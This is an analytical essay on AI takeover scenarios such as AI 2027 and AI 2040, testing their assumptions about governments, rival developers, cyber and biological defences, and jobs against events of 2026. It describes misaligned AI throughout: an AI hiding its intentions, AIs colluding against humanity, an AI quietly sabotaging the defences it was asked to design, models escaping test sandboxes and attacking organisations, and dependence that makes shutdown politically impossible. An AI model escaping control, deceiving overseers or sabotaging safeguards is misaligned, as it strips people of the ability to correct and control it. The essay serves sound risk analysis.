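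Forecasters disagree about which of these cases is more realistic. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it takes less than three years. He told the AXRP podcast that his median was about two years, with a one-in-five chance of roughly ten years or more. On these figures, the defence has about a 30 per cent chance of working well for legislation and about a 20 per cent chance of failing. The model in the project's mid-2026 update allows for the training needed to turn better software into better AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But in the same update, one of the project's forecasters thinks that AI's help in designing and making hardware, which the model leaves out, would make takeoffs of five years or more quite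 unlikely.

The ratio also differs between backgrounds. In *AI 2027*, the Department of Defense requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and most employees have them within two months. The White House sets up its joint committee in the same month as the leak. If the executive can act in two months, a nine-month takeoff gives a ratio of 4.5, so the defence applies much better to Congress and the courts than to the President.

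*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes observing how institutions respond to AI. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies, and if it overwhelms them within months, it has broken with that pattern. Makrehchi thinks institutions will probably be able to govern AI's typical effects, but he sees some risk of extreme effects that break the pattern. He points out that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, including the printing press and nuclear weapons. By his own account, however, printing took decades to govern, so the precedent is little reassurance if an AI takeoff lasts a year.

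The record of *AI 2027* so far gives some support to holding the background fixed. *AI 2027* lets parts of the world change, and two of those changes have not appeared as predicted. In the scenario, China's leadership commits fully to AI and begins merging the country's research in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project concludes that this seems not to have happened. The project's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become as a public issue, because the survey it relied on showed no increase. The team suspects the survey was a poor measure, since AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier. Still, a writer who had held both fixed would have scored better on these two predictions.

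Lifland gives a more practical reason for concentrating on short takeoffs. Long ones are harder to analyse, and they feel less pressing to him because people will be able to deal with them later. This justifies giving short takeoffs more attention, but it doesn't make them more probable.

### Where the defence weakens

The figure of 5.3 years comes from ordinary lawmaking, and governments act much faster in an emergency. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week. A one-year takeoff is about eight times as long as the Patriot Act took. But emergency lawmaking helps only if legislators know there is an emergency. In *AI 2027* the public first hears of Agent-4 in October 2027 and superintelligence arrives in December, so a law that took 45 days would come into effect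 a few weeks before superintelligence at best. The law might also make matters worse, for example by giving OpenBrain more money and computing power to beat China.

Much can also change before the takeoff begins. The relevant period runs from when a scenario is finished to the end of the takeoff it describes. In *AI 2027* that is about 2.7 years, or half the time the EU needed. Lifland told AXRP that his median date for superintelligence was about 2036, eleven years after the scenario came out. That is twice as long as the EU needed, even if the takeoff itself is short. The team's forecasts have since become slightly shorter, and one member now gives a 60 per cent chance of fully automated coding by January 2030. Even so, a writer who expects a sudden takeoff in 2030 has good reason to hold the world fixed during that year, but much less reason to assume that the world will still look like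 2026 when the year begins.

The length of the takeoff also depends partly on the background. In *AI 2040*, governments stretch it over a decade. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that nobody slows it down this way, so citing a one-year takeoff from those forecasts as a reason to hold governments fixed is circular. The forecasts do support the narrower conclusion that governments may have only about a year to act if they wait for the takeoff to begin.

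## Governments, legislatures and courts

In *AI 2027*, the American government changes a good deal between February 2027 and the end of 2028, almost entirely in the executive branch. The White House gains new powers and a share in running OpenBrain, while Congress passes a few relief payments and the courts decide nothing. *AI 2040* instead depicts a US government that makes good choices every time. Events in 2026 allow a partial check on both scenarios.

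### The state in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, when OpenBrain presents Agent-2 in February 2027, officials are most interested in its skill at hacking. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is happening at the time. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. In a note on Congress and the courts, Kokotajlo and colleagues also list what OpenBrain can gain from the White House: less red tape, help with security, federal action that overrides state laws, and perhaps measures that slow its competitors.

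In July, American companies that have fallen behind ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. In August the White House tightens export controls on chips and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. It also draws up plans to take the other companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. A much smaller group of officials plans what to do if an AI escapes control.

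Congress enters the story in October, after the memo leaks. It sends subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. The White House creates the Oversight Committee by amending its existing contract with OpenBrain, so it needs no new law. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The committee then votes, and the subpoenas lead to nothing in either ending.

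| Institution | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| White House | The President turns down China's offer of a pause, and senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 | The President merges rival companies' projects into OpenBrain and shares control of its AI with executives |
| Congress | Its most powerful members get access to Agent-5, which begins trading favours | Passes a few relief payments for displaced workers |
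| Courts | Play no part | Make no ruling, though the committee worries how they would react if it decided the election |
| Other governments | Watch the American and Chinese arms build-up in horror | Some European leaders call for an AI effort of their own |

The assumption about Congress is least plausible in the slowdown ending. By March 2028 AI is voters' top concern, and mostly they want it to stop. In September the opposition candidate proposes that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be "much too slow", which mostly satisfies the public, and he wins easily in November. That exchange comes eleven months after the leak, about seven times as long as Congress needed to pass the Patriot Act. Slowness therefore explains Congress's absence in the autumn of 2027 much better than its absence the following summer. The scenario gives no reason why legislators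 who wanted above all to stop AI have passed only relief payments in an election year.

The courts do not intervene, partly because nobody sues. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that this works because the rivals' leaders cooperate, accepting token payments and filing no lawsuits in return for a place in the merged project.

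If one of them had sued, a court might have ruled in time. President Truman seized America's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, and the Supreme Court did so after 55 days. On that timetable, a final ruling on the OpenBrain merger would come around January 2028, about three months before superintelligence arrives in the slowdown ending.

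However, a court that blocked the merger could make the outcome worse. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent by slowing down, and regains it because the merger gives it five times DeepCent's computing power. Without the merger, it would have about twice as much, and the committee would face more pressure to cut its safety work short.

### Criticism of the scenario's politics

In *agi probably not 2027* (2025), SE Gyges criticizes the scenario's politics as well as its technical forecasts. Gyges points out that the merger greatly benefits the leading company, since the government liquidates the company's competitors and lets it absorb their staff and hardware. Gyges also objects that Chinese AI turns out misaligned in both endings, which makes AI safety and an American victory the same goal.

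In a LessWrong discussion of the critique, one reader agreed that the government behaved in unexpected ways and found the scenario oddly flattering to Donald Trump and JD Vance. One of the scenario's authors replied that many people wrongly believe it shows a competent government. In the authors' opinion, it shows "an incompetent, bumbling government" captured by corporate lobbyists and chief executives, definitely in the race ending and to a large extent in the slowdown ending. The reader accepted that the story contains some capture and incompetence but still found the executive branch's foresight implausible.

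AI 2027 portrays the US government as both credulous and capable. The President accepts his industry advisers' advice on nationalisation and OpenBrain's assurance that its systems are obedient. But his White House also catches the last Chinese spy, prepares for a rogue AI before anyone outside knows there is a problem, and arranges a merger of six companies within about a month. A less capable administration would hardly change the race ending, which is already a catastrophe. It would make the slowdown ending much harder to reach, because that ending depends on the merger and on officials who can run a joint committee with the executives they are supposed to restrain.

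Gyges also points out that *AI 2027* may have influenced the government it describes. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President Vance said he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Gyges concludes that Vance mainly learned from the story to fear China. Another commenter counted it as a success that Vance didn't reject a pause outright, since Washington had worried about Chinese competition for over a decade. We can't tell from the interview how much the scenario influenced Vance, but it does show that people in government can read forecasts about their own actions, and *AI 2027* leaves that feedback out.

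### Good government by stipulation

*AI 2040*, by contrast, assumes a wise American government, one that Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten as wise "by narrative fiat". It doesn't assume the same of other countries, so the team put much of its effort into explaining why China would accept a deal. In the scenario, China shares American worries about the pace of change, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The American offer needs no similar explanation, because the President is assumed to be wise and makes the offer after several alarming episodes with new models.

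In the scenario, the political will for later reforms comes from AI advisers. Forecasting tools grow into a wide set of these advisers, which voters, politicians and journalists use to predict what each policy would do. Alexander calls this explanation the team's "excuse". It assumes that people would trust the advisers and act on their predictions.

In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen says that the scenario discussed American governance only "briefly", and that the subject is "further outside our domains of expertise" than the rest. He expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure against regulation, and an anti-AI public to push just as hard for it. He asks for better designs for a regulator that judges well, resists capture, and gives those who already hold power a reason to support it. He also wants ideas for improving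 government in general, from making it easier to hire technical staff to amending the constitution.

The scenario states its assumption of good government but gives no estimate of how often it would hold. The deal has to survive three presidential terms, beginning in 2029, 2033 and 2037. If each administration had, for illustration, a 90 per cent chance of keeping to the deal, the chance that all three did would be 73 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it would be 34 per cent. Alexander names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. America left that agreement after a change of President, the sort of event that the assumption of good government excludes.

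Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, has identified a way in which a later bad government could leave the world worse off than if the plan in *AI 2040* had never been tried. According to the AI Futures Project, he objects that the plan adds "dry tinder" because it lets countries build a great deal of computing power but forbids them to use it for the most dangerous research. If the rules broke down, developers could quickly redirect all of it to that research. Larsen would like a version of the plan that limits the computing power itself, so that developers would have less to redirect if the rules failed.

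Readers also raised political objections. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that, just as only Nixon could have opened relations with China, only a right-wing President with firm support from his own side and at least some trust from the other could put the deal together, and that this would have to happen within three or four years. Another passage in the same discussion compares concentrating political power in order to solve AI to burning down a house to unclog the sink. A government with enough power to carry out the plan could also abuse that power, and a scenario that assumes good choices leaves out this danger without showing how to prevent it.

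### How governments responded in 2026

The White House reversed itself on AI safety in little more than a year. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts how President Trump, on his first day back in office in January 2025, revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Three days later, another order effectively ended the testing requirements. Then Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at exploiting software weaknesses that the government considered it a national security risk. By spring 2026, the White House was opposing the company's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120.

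Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no set threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request, but that would have worsened its relations with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

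This fits the part of *AI 2027* in which the executive is the only branch that can act quickly. It fits the President's behaviour less well. In the scenario, he responds to Agent-2, a model almost as good as the best human hackers, only by tightening a contract, whereas the real White House tried to decide who could use such a model. The fictional President had no release to restrict, because OpenBrain had already chosen to keep Agent-2 to itself. Even so, the real administration was more willing to interfere than the fictional one, and became willing sooner.

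In the same weeks, Congress worked mostly on other matters. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a bill that would make AI companies verify ages and bar minors from AI companions. Two House members introduced a bill that would enact more than 20 recommendations from an earlier task force and give the government's AI testing centre formal authority. A third member withdrew his support from a broader bill because he thought its safety standards were too weak to justify overriding state laws. Sources told Transformer that another child-safety bill was unlikely to reach the floor. Legislators were reacting to AI, but they made progress most easily on harms that parents could already see.

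The note in *AI 2027* also describes the White House helping the industry by overriding state legislation. In practice, the Trump administration worked to stop AI bills in at least six Republican states, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. Courts can affect AI regulation without ruling on a dangerous model, since a decision against Colorado would weaken a restriction that a legislature had already passed.

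The EU's AI Act was already law when OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Act's new enforcement powers were in effect by August, and in October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents these requests as the Act's first test. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only asked questions and was assessing the answers.

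By mid-October, lawyers were disputing whether the Act covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers models still inside a company bears on *AI 2027*. In that scenario, OpenBrain has agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute never learns about the most important models. The EU doesn't know about them either, because OpenBrain has not released its best models there. The scenario's picture of foreign regulators will look accurate unless the Commission establishes that the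 Act covers internal models, which would close a gap that OpenBrain relies on.

### From 2026 to a fast takeoff

The European case suggests a shorter adjustment time than the 5.3 years the AI Act took. With the powers already in place, a formal investigation would open about five and a half months after the first disclosure, which is about half the length of a one-year takeoff. Laws that exist before a takeoff begins can therefore matter during it, even when there is no time to write new ones.

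Even after an investigation opens, a fine can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another recent law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023, and imposed its first fine two years later. A fine might also do a company little financial harm. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue and $40 billion of computing costs in 2026, so the largest possible fine for that year would be about $1 billion, less than the company spends on computing in ten days.

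If the 2026 timetable started at the October leak in *AI 2027*, requests for information would follow in January 2028 and a formal investigation in March or April. That would also be too late to matter in the race ending.

The year's events can't show how institutions would cope with the dangers of a fast takeoff. The companies disclosed the breaches themselves, the damage was limited, and officials had months to think before anything much more capable arrived. In AI 2027, by contrast, Agent-4 hides its intentions and improves every week. A government that handles a hacking incident well shows it can respond to visible harm, but that is weak evidence that it could respond to harm an AI system conceals. Alexander, who recommends a demanding role for government, thinks even a nimble and competent one would struggle if the whole change took a year or two.

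### Which way the estimate moves

A scenario that holds governments fixed is too pessimistic if governments learn. The clearest case so far is the American reversal over Mythos. An administration that had dismissed safety testing changed its behaviour after seeing what a single model could do, although nobody had died. A scenario written in early 2025 that assumed Washington would stay indifferent until a catastrophe would have been wrong within about fifteen months. Each such episode can also leave governments better prepared for the next, for example with a testing centre that has legal authority or officials who have handled a dangerous model before.

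The same assumption makes a scenario too optimistic when institutions decay, for example through capture. In Florida, a political fund called Leading the Future endorsed the Speaker of the House, who later blocked the governor's AI bill. Advocates and the governor blamed tech lobbying. Another fund, backed by Meta and Google, spent $2.4 million on California's legislative races in four days. The pressure that Larsen expects when trillions are at stake is far greater. A regulator can also lose its staff or legal powers and still exist on paper, so a scenario that counts it as a safeguard overstates the protection.

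Dependence on AI may prove harder to reverse than either. The White House reportedly opposed wider access to Mythos partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government. Although it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, it was also preparing guidance to help agencies adopt the model. Officials were restraining a company whose product they wanted. This conflict is much greater in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the senior officials who would have to order Agent-5's shutdown would find losing it as disabling as working without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. If a state also comes to rely on taxes from AI instead of from workers, citizens have less leverage to make it act.

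A faster takeoff leaves governments less time to learn, but it doesn't necessarily keep them from becoming dependent on AI. Officials need incidents, hearings and elections to change course, and these take calendar time. Dependence grows with the usefulness of AI, and can grow within months if the systems are good enough. Institutions have many chances to learn before their advisers become indispensable in a ten-year takeoff, whereas a one-year takeoff could make them just as dependent with almost none of the learning. The faster a scenario runs, the more likely it is that assuming an unchanged government is optimistic.

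## Rival developers and defenders

Rival AI companies, and anyone who uses AI to protect a network or a hospital, could also get in the way of a misaligned system, but *AI 2027* gives them only a small role. In the race ending, nobody else's AI seriously resists when Consensus-1, the system that results from the American and Chinese AIs' bargain, turns on humanity.

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues that the scenario implicitly lets the leading AI gain godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's own technology forecasts, which include cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He accepts the world of the scenario and works out what would happen if both sides had advanced AI, leaving aside how soon superintelligence will come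 and whether it is dangerous by default.

### Buterin's case for defence

Consensus-1's weapons are pathogens that spread silently through nearly the whole population before they kill. Buterin lists measures that would make this much harder. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18, and Buterin puts the combined effect at perhaps 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. That is true only near the top of his range, since one measles case infects about 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. His point about detection is stronger. Monitors that pick up unfamiliar viral sequences in the environment would probably reveal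 a silent pathogen before it had reached everyone.

Buterin calls such a war extremely dangerous even with these defences, and his biological measures don't address some of the scenario's other weapons, such as mosquito-sized drones. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Suppose the AI could keep 80 per cent of what it wants by staying at peace, and an attack would bring it either everything or nothing. Attacking would then make sense only if the chance of success were above 80 per cent.

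Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. In the short term, he expects attackers to find many bugs if only they have a superhuman bug-finding tool. Once such tools are openly available, developers can run them on every version of a program before releasing it, which he expects will leave attackers little to find. He allows two exceptions: flaws that arise because nobody has stated precisely what the program should do, and unimportant software, where companies will prefer new features to better security. He thinks neither applies to the systems that keep people alive, but the first might, since power grid software has to encode complicated rules about who may switch off what, and when.

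*AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin also argues that if these copies couldn't produce secure code for critical systems, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. His argument shows that secure code is achievable in that world, but the copies belong to the attacker, so it doesn't show that anyone else would get the code.

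Buterin wants to counter superhuman persuasion with a less uniform information environment and with AI that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person. A politician facing the persuader would then have help from an AI analyst only slightly less intelligent than it. He concedes that getting everyone to adopt such tools in a few years would be very difficult. But it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have them, because the scenario's important decisions all fall within one election cycle.

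Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security in enough places, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all of their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first may or may not hold, depending on choices governments make over the next few years. He acknowledges that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today and that his arguments get stronger the longer superintelligence takes, and he still favours slowing AI down.

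### Replies from the scenario's authors

AI 2027 never describes what happens to competing companies in its race ending. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a point-by-point reply to Vitalik Buterin, Kokotajlo (2025) writes that he pictures the leading AIs and their companies buying up, partnering with or crushing their rivals during 2028. In his account, the new technologies still appear, but almost all of them come from AIs working towards the same misaligned goals. The race ending therefore depends on an unstated assumption that no independent rivals remain. Kokotajlo agrees that if an independent company with trustworthy AI survived 2028, it could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack, including a biological one.

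Kokotajlo doubts that such a company could keep up. He argues that a six-month lead is probably too much to overcome in such a fast takeoff, because the stronger AI could invent a strategy that the defenders hadn't thought of or sabotage their work. The same lead in months also becomes a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up. At Agent-4's pace, a company three months behind would be missing what would ordinarily be about 13 years of progress. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff. But at least one would need AI that shares human goals, and he expects the extra work of achieving this to delay a company by more than three months.

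Davidson, the critic of *AI 2040*'s build-up of computing power, thinks a six-month lead matters much less, because an AI takeover needs factories, robots and power plants. These take years to build, and a rival can use those years too. In *AI 2027*, about 30 months pass between superintelligence and the attack, so a company six months behind would still have about 24 months to install defences. Davidson and Kokotajlo are measuring the lead against different tasks. Six months is enormous if a rival has to match the leader's inventions, but short if it only has to fit filters and secure networks before an attack. Their main disagreement is then whether the rival still exists after 2028.

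Davidson sees this as a reason to oppose merging American AI companies into a single project. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the merger helps OpenBrain stay ahead of China. *AI 2027* does not account for the fact that the merger also removes the companies best placed to resist OpenBrain's AI if the repairs to it fail.

Defences must also be in use when the attack comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, asked in Kokotajlo's discussion thread why, before chatbots began causing delusions, nobody had built an AI that talks people out of them. He added that even after a disaster, societies often fail to invest in preventing the next one. Partial deployment can make defences much less effective. Suppose each of Buterin's three measures covers half of all infections, independently of the others. The factors by which they reduce transmission fall from 4, 3 and 1.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2.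 Together they reduce transmission by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18.

An attacker can also choose when to act, so defenders have to be ready the whole time. If defences had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious gap each month, the chance of at least one gap over 30 months would be 79 per cent. An AI could wait for such a gap. A close rival would make waiting riskier, because the rival could use the time to catch up or expose the plan.

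The researcher Abram Demski argued that more time would not help if the best AIs all belonged to one coalition, because people who wanted better defences would have to ask the attacker to design them, and it could quietly do the job badly. Davidson proposed that human experts draw up their own list of promising defences, so that a conspicuous gap in the AI's list would expose the sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that people seldom agree on what such a gap means. He argued that the public doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, yet few people treat its failure to pursue better corporate governance as proof of bad intent. He accepted that the situation would be different if all of OpenBrain distrusted its AI and insisted on defences, but he had imagined leaders who trust it and a few worried junior staff.

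Even successful defences might only change how humanity loses. Kokotajlo points out that France could make its power grid impossible to hack and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He admits that events would probably be messier than *AI 2027* describes, and says that the team was under pressure to keep the story short and simple. Messier events would make extinction by mid-2030 less certain, but would do much less to reduce the chance that humans lose control.

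Having more rival developers doesn't help if all of them build misaligned AI. The researcher Lukas Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans, since a single defector could expose the others in return for a reward. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that humans would credibly offer enough. Neither has much evidence, because no AI system has yet faced that choice.

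### Control without a seizure

Buterin's defences work by keeping an AI out, so they depend on it starting outside the systems it wants to control. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves, argues that people will put AI inside those systems. Organisations connect the best available AI to whatever makes money or saves lives, so by the time an AI is strong enough to threaten humanity, it will probably already be running much of the economy.

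The essay illustrates this with two investment firms that use equally good trading AIs. One has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The same pressure would work against Buterin's first condition. A police force that kept its own independent system would spend more or perform worse every year, and would need the system only in an emergency.

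Once people depend on an AI, switching it off becomes politically almost impossible. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. After an outcry over the cost and danger, President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. In one hypothetical case, a hospital that saves 100 lives a week adopts AI and begins saving 200. Removing the AI would then look like killing 100 patients a week, and with each better system, going back would mean losing more lives.

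This argument is strongest against turning off all AI at once. Replacing one company's AI with another's is easier, and the author notes that AI itself is making it cheaper to switch software. If a hospital suspected its AI, it could switch to a competitor's and keep saving 200 people a week, as long as a trustworthy competitor existed. The author accepts that the market might remain split among different AIs, but adds that every major developer is trying to build one system that beats all others at everything.

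The essay also defends holding institutions fixed. Its author recommends forecasting from the world as it is, without "injecting" any "convenient miracles" on humanity's behalf. This guards against wishful thinking about plans that nobody has started to carry out. But such a forecast can also miss responses that people will begin later, and whether they have time to begin depends on how long AI stays near the human level.

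### Human-level AI before superintelligence

If AI about as capable as skilled people exists for several years before superintelligence, superintelligence will arrive in a world unlike today's. Fewer people will be surprised, because millions will already have worked alongside AI systems as capable as they are. Researchers will have had years to study how such systems go wrong. They will also be able to use these systems to improve safety methods and to do jobs they wouldn't trust a stronger system to do, including monitoring the stronger system.

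*AI 2027* describes a nine-month takeoff, which leaves people little time to make use of human-level AI. A scenario with three years of human-level AI would have to describe what people did with those years, even if it ended just as badly. Many researchers disagree with MIRI because they put much of their hope in that period, so a scenario that skipped it would also leave out the reason for their disagreement.

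Years of human-level AI might still fail to prepare anyone for superintelligence. A method that controls a weak system may fail once the system is strong enough to escape, and there may be no chance to recover from the first such failure. Human-level systems could also deceive the people studying them, or make organisations dependent on them in the way *Takeover Not Required* describes. Nobody knows how long the period will last. But these objections all concern what happens in a world that human-level AI has already changed, so a forecaster who accepts them all still can't treat superintelligence as arriving in the world of 2025.

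### The gap between developers in 2026

*AI 2027* places the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In late 2026 the leading companies were closer together than that. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the group's index of general ability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then about seven weeks old. Less than three weeks later, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

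Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter more for Buterin's argument, because hospitals, small countries and volunteers could use them without a leading company's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each new open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

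Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a slightly longer one for the first months of 2026. On cybersecurity tests, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag about twice Raschka's figure. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that the lag depends on whether the test questions are public, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

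| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
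| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The scenario's range therefore fits open-weight models fairly well but puts the top closed developers too far apart. So far this favours Buterin, since no company has had a lead like OpenBrain's, at least among released models. Kokotajlo's condition that several companies be within three months of the frontier also seems to be met.

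However, it holds at the 2026 pace, and Buterin was asking for it during a takeoff. These measurements also compare only models that the public can use, so if a real company kept its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does, they would not show its lead. A small gap today is weak evidence against the worst case that Buterin himself described in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a sudden leap after which one developer finds every further improvement before anyone else and takes over.

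Defenders also need chips to run the models they download. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. A French hospital can download Kimi the day its weights appear, but it can run far fewer copies than a leading American company can. A small gap in ability also doesn't make the follower's AI trustworthy. As Demski pointed out, even if there were hundreds of companies, they would train on similar data with similar methods, so their systems might share the same flaws.

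### Attack and defence in 2026

Buterin's prediction about cybersecurity got some support in October 2026 from work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program can't misbehave in certain ways and having a computer check the proof. This used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Eight days later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a chip family far more widely used than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's proofs. Human experts guided the AI in that project.

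These results show that AI is making strong defences cheaper, as Buterin expected, but they don't yet show that whole systems are safe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic's guarantees apply to 239 chosen test programs, to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and to a model of the chip and operating system. An attacker could enter the same library another way, or exploit differences between a real chip and the model.

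AI also became better at finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, and the people involved mainly managed the project and checked computations.

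The flaw in HAWK shows a limit of verified software. A proof that a program carries out a signature scheme correctly gives no protection if the scheme itself is weak, so a perfect implementation of HAWK would have had the same flaw. However, no system in use depended on HAWK. It was under public review by the American standards agency NIST. The review exists to find such flaws, and earlier candidates had failed too, one of them after about an hour's work on a laptop. The discovery shows that AI can make original advances in attacking cryptography, but in this case it helped the defenders, because they learned of the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme. An attacker who found it first could have kept it secret until HAWK came into use.

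Neither result compares how quickly attackers can use new flaws with how quickly people can repair them, so neither measures the balance between attack and defence. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that strained the teams who respond to them. Lambert reads the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet, but he expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

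A public security fix can make users less safe until they install it, because it can help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which an open-weight model worked out attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Buterin wants capable AI to spread so that more people can protect themselves, but it also reaches attackers, who don't have to wait for millions of users to install an update.

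## Jobs, wages and economic growth

A hospital can download a new AI model in an afternoon but may need years to reorganise its staff around it. Writers on AI takeover and economists tend to simplify this delay in opposite ways. In many takeover scenarios, AI advances rapidly while the labour market barely affects what happens. In many economic forecasts, AI also advances a long way, but growth and employment stay close to their historical trends.

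Either simplification can distort an estimate of risk, because jobs give ordinary people some influence over what happens with AI. People who lose their jobs may vote for restrictions on AI, but once nobody needs their work, they can no longer threaten to withhold it.

### Jobs in *AI 2027*

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI has destroyed some jobs and created others by late 2026, and the stock market has risen 30 per cent that year. Junior programmers struggle because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who know how to manage teams of AIs earn a lot. By July 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers.

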